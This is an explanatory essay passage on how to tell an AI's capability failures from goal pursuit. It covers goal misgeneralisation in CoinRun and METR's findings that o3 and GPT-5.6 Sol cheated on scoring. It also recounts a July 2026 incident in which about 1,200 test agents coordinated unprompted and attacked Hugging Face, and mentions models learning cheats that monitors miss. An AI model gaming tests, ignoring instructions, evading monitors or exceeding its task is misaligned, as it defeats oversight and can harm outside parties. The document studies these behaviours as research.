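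Codex could write better code, since it did so when given correct examples. The evidence that it could tell what the user wanted is weaker, because the researchers only assumed that it could easily learn to detect the instruction. They thought it unlikely that the bugs had merely confused the model, because its training data contained plenty of similar code.

A model can fail this test without pursuing a goal. The paper suggests that Codex is better described as "trying" to continue the prompt than as trying to help, and buggy code is a natural continuation of buggy code. Ben, the student who fills in every blank out of habit, also fails, because he could leave a question unanswered and can read that wrong answers lose marks. The test separates what a model can't do from what it can do but doesn't, and the second kind of failure can come from habits as well as goals.

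### Bringing out a hidden ability

Both tests depend on *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show an ability it doesn't normally use. The easiest method is a better prompt, such as the advice to read carefully that led ChatGPT to solve the farmer's puzzle.

Another method is to let the model retry. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of a set of problems on the first attempt, and 72.3 per cent when a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. So most of its first failures were on problems that it could sometimes solve. Retries can also overstate a model's ability, because anyone who guesses 100 times at a question with four options will almost certainly hit the right one. Working programs are much harder to produce by luck, but producing one correct program in a hundred doesn't show that the model can identify it. Codex seems to have had some ability to do so. In a version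 with further training, picking the program to which the model had given the highest average probability beat a random pick by 11.6 percentage points on average.

The third method is further training. The researchers trained Codex on correct solutions to more programming problems, which raised its first-attempt success rate by an average of 6.5 percentage points across model sizes. A gain from training is harder to interpret than a gain from a prompt, because training can teach a new skill as well as reveal an existing one. But the researchers had removed every problem that the largest Codex model failed in all 100 attempts, so that model, at least, trained only on problems it could already sometimes solve.

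If one of these methods works, the model had the ability, or something very close to it, but we learn much less if none of them works. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail a hundred attempts in a row about 37 per cent of the time. Nobody can try every prompt, and the one that works may look irrelevant beforehand. Models might also underperform deliberately, in which case a low estimate of their ability would be the result of a goal.

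### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) sets skills aside and starts from Dennett's idea that we may ascribe a goal to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better a supposed goal predicts that behaviour than chance does.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and runs towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. "It wants cheese" isn't yet a prediction, because a mouse that wants cheese may be more or less good at getting it. For each level of success, the researchers therefore take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal. They then choose the level that fits the mouse best, which is 80 per cent. A prediction earns the natural logarithm of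 the probability it gave to what the mouse did:

goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

chance: ln 0.5 = −0.69

goal-directedness: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions, and one that picks at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

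Suppose a mouse has a cold and runs the right way only 55 per cent of the time (an invented figure). Its score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure falls to 0.005, although it may want the cheese as much as ever. On Everitt and colleagues' measure, it would score 1 if it did as well as its sense of smell allowed. If MacDermott and colleagues knew about the cold, they could correct the low score by basing their prediction on what the mouse smells instead of where the cheese is. The score would then return to 0.69 if the mouse always followed what it smelled.

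To use the measure, researchers need a supposed goal, or at least a list of things the goal might concern. They also need an environment in which they can try out other behaviour, so a recording of the system isn't enough. The calculation may be impractical for large problems.

The choice of what to put on the list can ruin the result. Any system that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score for the goal of behaving in exactly that way, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes wouldn't be very insightful. But if they leave the system's real target off the list, the score will be misleadingly low. They therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goals, since the system may still have them.

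Easy goals cause another problem. When the researchers enlarged the area that counted as the goal in a simulated world with a cliff, agents that navigated perfectly scored lower for that goal, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The agents still scored highly for a narrower goal, the nearest part of the area, because they always went there. The tennis player in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises the same problem.

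The score also depends on the situations a system gets into, so two almost identical systems can receive very different scores if their first steps lead them into different situations.

### Checking a wrong move against the model's own map

A capability failure may be visible inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the 2026 study in which useless keys distracted an agent, tested this in grids without keys. The researchers trained a probe to reconstruct the agent's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9 per cent of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed grid had been the real one. Many of the errors may therefore have come from an inaccurate picture of the grid, with the agent still heading for where it took the goal to be.

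That percentage is rather uncertain. The agent had only four possible moves, and often more than one was equally good, so some wrong moves would fit almost any map by chance. The probe identified only about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. The researchers could change the agent's choices only by altering its internal activity in every layer at once, and they say they haven't yet shown that the map causes the moves.

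A simpler result from the same study is better evidence of steering. When the researchers rotated or reflected the grid, or swapped the start and the goal, the agent did about as well as before.

### Motivation or obedience

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The ratings correlated with the quality of the work, as judged by another model, at 0.33 to 0.41. The models may try harder at tasks they rate highly. Or they may have learned to call a task motivating if it is a kind they do well, since explaining a piece of code tends to get a higher rating than counting to a billion.

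Nahum and colleagues also repeated the "why bother" experiment in more detail. Models told that a task was meaningless put in less effort and did worse work. Encouragement, including the promise of a $1,000 reward, had mixed effects. They conclude that models behave as if they have motivation. But one of their discouraging prompts included the words "no point in trying hard", which is very close to an instruction not to try. An obedient model would do worse after reading it even if it had no motivation.

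### Goals that nobody mentioned

All these measures test whether a system pursues a goal that the researchers have given it or guessed, so a low score doesn't rule out another goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. Gemini 1.5 Pro could therefore have taken single readings because it was competently pursuing brevity. The scores wouldn't show this, but errors that always go in one direction, or skilful pursuit of the wrong outcome, might be signs of another goal.

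A high score doesn't show that a system has a goal of its own either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used its skills to build towers because it was told to. The Functional Intentionality Test described in *Defining AI Agents* has the same limit. On its scale for purpose, a system that can restate its goal but is easy to redirect gets level 1, and one that keeps its goal within a single context gets level 2. A system could reach a higher level by sticking to someone else's instructions.

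In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to get past this limit by offering models something they seemed to want. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings correctly predicted 94 per cent of further choices. The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition.

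Three AI judges, who didn't know which outcome was at stake, compared work done for an outcome the model ranked high with work done for one it ranked low. The work for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. But work done when the prompt urged the model to do well beat ordinary work 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it.

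This counts against treating an orderly set of preferences, such as GPT-4o's ranking of lives by nationality, as a set of goals. It isn't conclusive, because the models may not have believed the offer. A person who cares about saving lives might not write a better essay if a stranger said that doing so would save some.

Still, the models didn't completely ignore the promised outcomes. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the models' work beat work with no sponsor only 40.5 per cent of the time. Nobody had asked them to write worse, so of all these experiments, this result comes closest to showing a goal that didn't come from the instructions. It could also be a habit, since Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, and bad work may be a weak form of refusal. Reversing the offer, so that the harmful cause received the money unless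 the model's essay won, would help to separate the two explanations. A model with the goal of preventing the harm should then write better than usual, while one with a habit of avoiding harmful topics should still write worse.

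## Running past the coin and cheating on tests: failures that point to an objective

An AI that skilfully pursues the wrong outcome is easiest to recognise in a simple video game. In CoinRun, a figure starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent earned 10 points for reaching it and nothing for anything else. The agent was a network that chose its moves based on the picture on the screen, so it had no written instructions to misread.

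When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still ran and jumped to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning a trained system keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A script that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got the coin 55.5 per cent of the time by running into it. The agent's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level the agent ended up jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall, with the coin in plain view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their own remedy, so a poor result suited them, but one of Langosco's colleagues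 told them that their scoring method was reasonable.

### What moving the coin reveals

In the training levels, an agent that wants the coin behaves exactly like one that wants to reach the end, but the two behave differently once the coin is moved. If the agent had been unable to cope with the new levels, it would have died or got stuck, and if it had been moving aimlessly, it would have finished in different places. Instead, it repeatedly used its skills to reach the same place. The three wrong birthdays, by contrast, were all different, and they don't suggest that the model was pursuing any outcome beyond producing an answer.

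The agent may have missed the coin because it couldn't recognise one unless it was next to a wall. That would be a capability failure, but it wouldn't explain why the agent kept working its way to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. It compares how well a path is explained by an agent heading for a particular square of a grid and by a device that only reacts to whatever is directly in front of it. They tried this on paths they had written themselves. A path that led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be was millions of times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. When a path wandered at random until it happened to meet a familiar route, the method gave only about a 7 per cent chance that an agent had produced it. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger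 environments, so for CoinRun itself we have to rely on watching what the agent does.

The wrong target was easy to correct. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, spread the coins over the last fifth of each level, and their agent then found coins anywhere. So the agents were able to learn to go for coins. In the original training, either target worked equally well, and the agent learned the one that was apparently easier.

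### A goal or a habit of moving right

A habit of moving right would explain the result about as well as a goal would. An agent that moves right and jumps over whatever is in the way would reach the end of the level without needing to represent it, because the end is always on the right.

One of Langosco and colleagues' experiments supports this. They let the agent pass through the end wall, and in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. An agent steering towards the wall should have stopped there or come back. But another part of the same system, which estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, so the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

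But "as far right as possible" is also an outcome that a system could steer towards. Researchers could test whether the agent has this goal or just a habit of moving right by building levels where a barrier blocks the direct path and the agent must first go left to reach the right-hand end. An agent with the habit would push against the barrier, while an agent with the goal would turn back and go round. They would first have to train the agent on some levels with detours, keeping the coin at the end. Otherwise, it might fail only because it had never learned to turn back.

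Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments comes close to this test. They trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse went to the corner anyway. Each maze was new, and the route to the corner often led away from it for a while, so a habit of going up and right would have left the mouse in a dead end. The mouse therefore seems to have had a goal in the sense that navigation software does. The researchers had not chosen that goal, since they had rewarded the mouse only for reaching the cheese.

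A system can also make silly mistakes while pursuing such a goal. In a third game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was nearly always worthwhile. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it even tried to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying. This last mistake makes more sense if the agent had a goal of collecting keys, though someone who saw nothing else might conclude that it had no goal.

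### One model with three time horizons

The CoinRun agent scored poorly on the measure it was trained on. Reward hacking is the opposite failure, in which a system scores well without producing the intended result. Language models now do this often enough to make their abilities hard to test.

In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new OpenAI model, on its software tasks. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task disallows. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate of Sol's 50 per cent time horizon depends almost entirely on how one counts those attempts:

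| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably. From other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR judged that Sol was not much more capable than other leading models. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

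For example, suppose a model tries a long task ten times. It solves the task honestly twice, cheats six times and gets lost twice. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if we leave out the attempts where it cheated, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. Depending on how we count cheating, the same ten attempts can suggest a model that usually can't do the task or one that nearly always finds a way to pass.

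METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for judging what work a model can be trusted with. But this method is misleading for a question about goals, because it groups attempts in which the model found the hidden answer with attempts in which it lost track of the task. A high failure rate can therefore hide the fact that a model was pursuing the score competently. We also can't tell from any of the three figures whether Sol could have done the tasks honestly. To find out, researchers could close the loophole and run the same task again. If Sol then solved it, that would show that it had been able to do the work but had taken a shortcut. If it looked for another loophole instead, that would be evidence of steering, because it would be pursuing the same outcome by a new route.

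### Whether models know that the user would object

In older cases of reward hacking, the system couldn't have known it was doing anything wrong. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of an agent trained on the game CoastRunners. The agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played. Language models, by contrast, can usually describe what their users want.

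METR's main example is o3, the model that claimed to have run code on a laptop. METR asked it to write a fast program to do a calculation, and it wrote one that looked up the answer the scoring software had already computed. METR then asked it ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it consistently answered that its cheating was what the user had intended.

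Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. METR added different instructions to another task and ran each version 20 times. o3 still planned to cheat in most attempts when told to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. When the prompt described the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of the 20 attempts. METR acknowledges that o3 could probably tell that this scenario was contrived.

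These answers show that o3 could recognise cheating, but they are weaker evidence of what it registered while cheating. METR asked about the plan only after o3 had written it, and a model may be able to judge a plan when questioned without having considered the user's wishes beforehand. OpenAI ran METR's detection method on o3's chains of thought, and the flagged ones contained reasoning about the loopholes much like the reasoning in o3's visible output. This shows that o3 planned the cheating, but not that it thought about what the user would say.

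In the case with ten "no" answers, o3 could tell what the user wanted, which meets one of the two conditions in the Codex test for misalignment. The other condition is that o3 could have written the fast program without cheating, and nobody knows whether it could.

### A large effort based on a false belief

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated for days and organised a joint effort that nobody had asked for. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR judged that their main aim was to understand how the test's scorer worked. Many noted that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely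 stopped them.

The investigation also found mistaken beliefs. Early on, the agents had worked out answers that the scorer would apparently have accepted. They believed that it would also check how they had got those answers and disqualify them, but as METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. Much of their effort over the following days, including the attack, therefore went into a problem that didn't exist. Some agents also made confident predictions about when their systems would restart, based on very little evidence, and were wrong. (One of the AI agents that METR used to analyse the records made up differences between two sets of them. METR relied heavily on such agents, so its account of the motives is somewhat tentative.)

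As with the woman and her umbrella, a false belief and a steady aim together explain what the agents did. If they hadn't been trying to pass the test, their belief about the scorer wouldn't have affected their behavior.

### Misread instructions

It is less clear what models are pursuing when they cheat. They may misunderstand what people are asking for. Test tasks often give the model a score to improve, and some let it read the program that calculates the score. o3 cheated more than 43 times as often on one set of tasks, where it could read the whole scoring program, as on another, although the first set may also have been harder. METR suggests that models may treat such tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge, especially when the task is to hack something. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in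 four scenarios and found that small changes to the prompt had a large effect, which we would expect if the wording were the problem.

Models may also forget a rule rather than decide to break it. METR left one task out of its count for this reason. The models often used operations the task had forbidden, and METR couldn't tell whether they had learned that doing so raised their score or had lost track of the instruction.

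But a misunderstanding should disappear once it's cleared up, and o3 kept cheating after METR explained what it meant. People who did the same tasks for METR earned more for better scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated the way o3 did. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had clear instructions about which method would count. Misunderstanding probably explains the cheating on tasks where o3 insisted that the user would approve, but it can't explain the cheating on tasks where o3 said the user wouldn't.

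### Trained habits

Cheating could also be a habit left over from training. METR points out that a model gets no reward for its score in an evaluation, so if it cheats there, it presumably learned to do so in training, where cheating earned reward. A model with this habit need not have any idea of a score. *Physics of RL* describes the extreme case, a model that has only memorised which action works in each training environment. Ben, the student who fills in every blank on an exam, learned his habit in a similar way.

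A strange failure by o3 fits this explanation well. In a task based on programming contests, o3 often assumed that it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them, but there were none. This was both a hallucination and an attempt to cheat. It looks like a routine that had worked in training and failed in a new setting. But a model that wanted a high score and falsely believed it had access to the answers might have done the same, so it would be useful to know what o3 does once it finds that they aren't there.

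Small models don't seem to develop such habits easily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes attempts to train Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights on programming tasks that had loopholes. The models learned to exploit these very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for loopholes. Training can reinforce a trick only if the model already tries it occasionally.

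The explanation also doesn't easily account for the variety of the cheating. Each loophole depends on how a particular test works, so a model that finds new ones can't just be repeating a memorised action. Its habit would have to be something like looking for whatever will make the test pass. A habit that broad is hard to distinguish from a goal, at least in the sense of "goal" that doesn't require desire.

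### A goal of the model's own

The best argument that models have the score as a goal of their own is that they use whatever means the situation offers, and keep doing so after being told not to. o3 cheated despite orders not to, unlike the profit-seeking shopkeepers, which had orders to do whatever it took. *Physics of RL* adds that some models have started to reason explicitly about reward, though nobody intended this.

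But the prompt usually supplies part of the goal. If a task asks for the highest possible score and forbids cheating, a model that cheats may be pursuing the instructed goal and ignoring the limits on it. That may be just as dangerous, but it doesn't require the model to have had a goal before it read the prompt. A model that tried to please a grader in a task that never mentioned one would be better evidence of such a goal.

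*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* proposes testing whether a model changes its behaviour when it comes to believe its grader prefers something else. This is much like the exam that separates Anna from Ben. Suppose a model that usually cheats on impossible tasks learns that this grader gives full marks for admitting that a task is impossible. If the model wants the marks, it should stop cheating and say the task is impossible.

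Even a model that passed this test might want the marks only as a means to something else. For example, it might have a long-term aim and believe its graders can stop it from achieving that aim. According to the post, its results so far fit both possibilities. Asking the model is unlikely to help. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a model that responded to almost any question about reward by reasoning at length about what the questioners wanted it to think they wanted, and so on, which left its answers open to nearly any interpretation.

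The agents in the Hugging Face incident don't fit the idea that each model wants its own score. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Many of these agents believed they had already lost their chance of passing, so they may not have been giving up much. A researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents, which could have led them to help one another out of habit.

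If developers penalise cheating in training and it returns in another form, that may not show that the model has a goal. METR cites work by OpenAI in which models trained not to exploit a task sometimes cheated in cleverer ways that were harder to detect. The models may have been finding new ways to pursue a goal, but the training could also explain the change. Training that punishes only the cheating a monitor catches will favour tricks the monitor misses, even in a model with no goal.

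A change of method during a single run is better evidence, because training can't have rewarded the new method in the meantime. When the agents in July decided that the scorer would reject their answers, they tried several other ways to pass and kept trying for days. They were steering toward a pass, which a narrow habit doesn't explain. It is harder to say whether passing was a goal of their own, because it was also the task they had been given.
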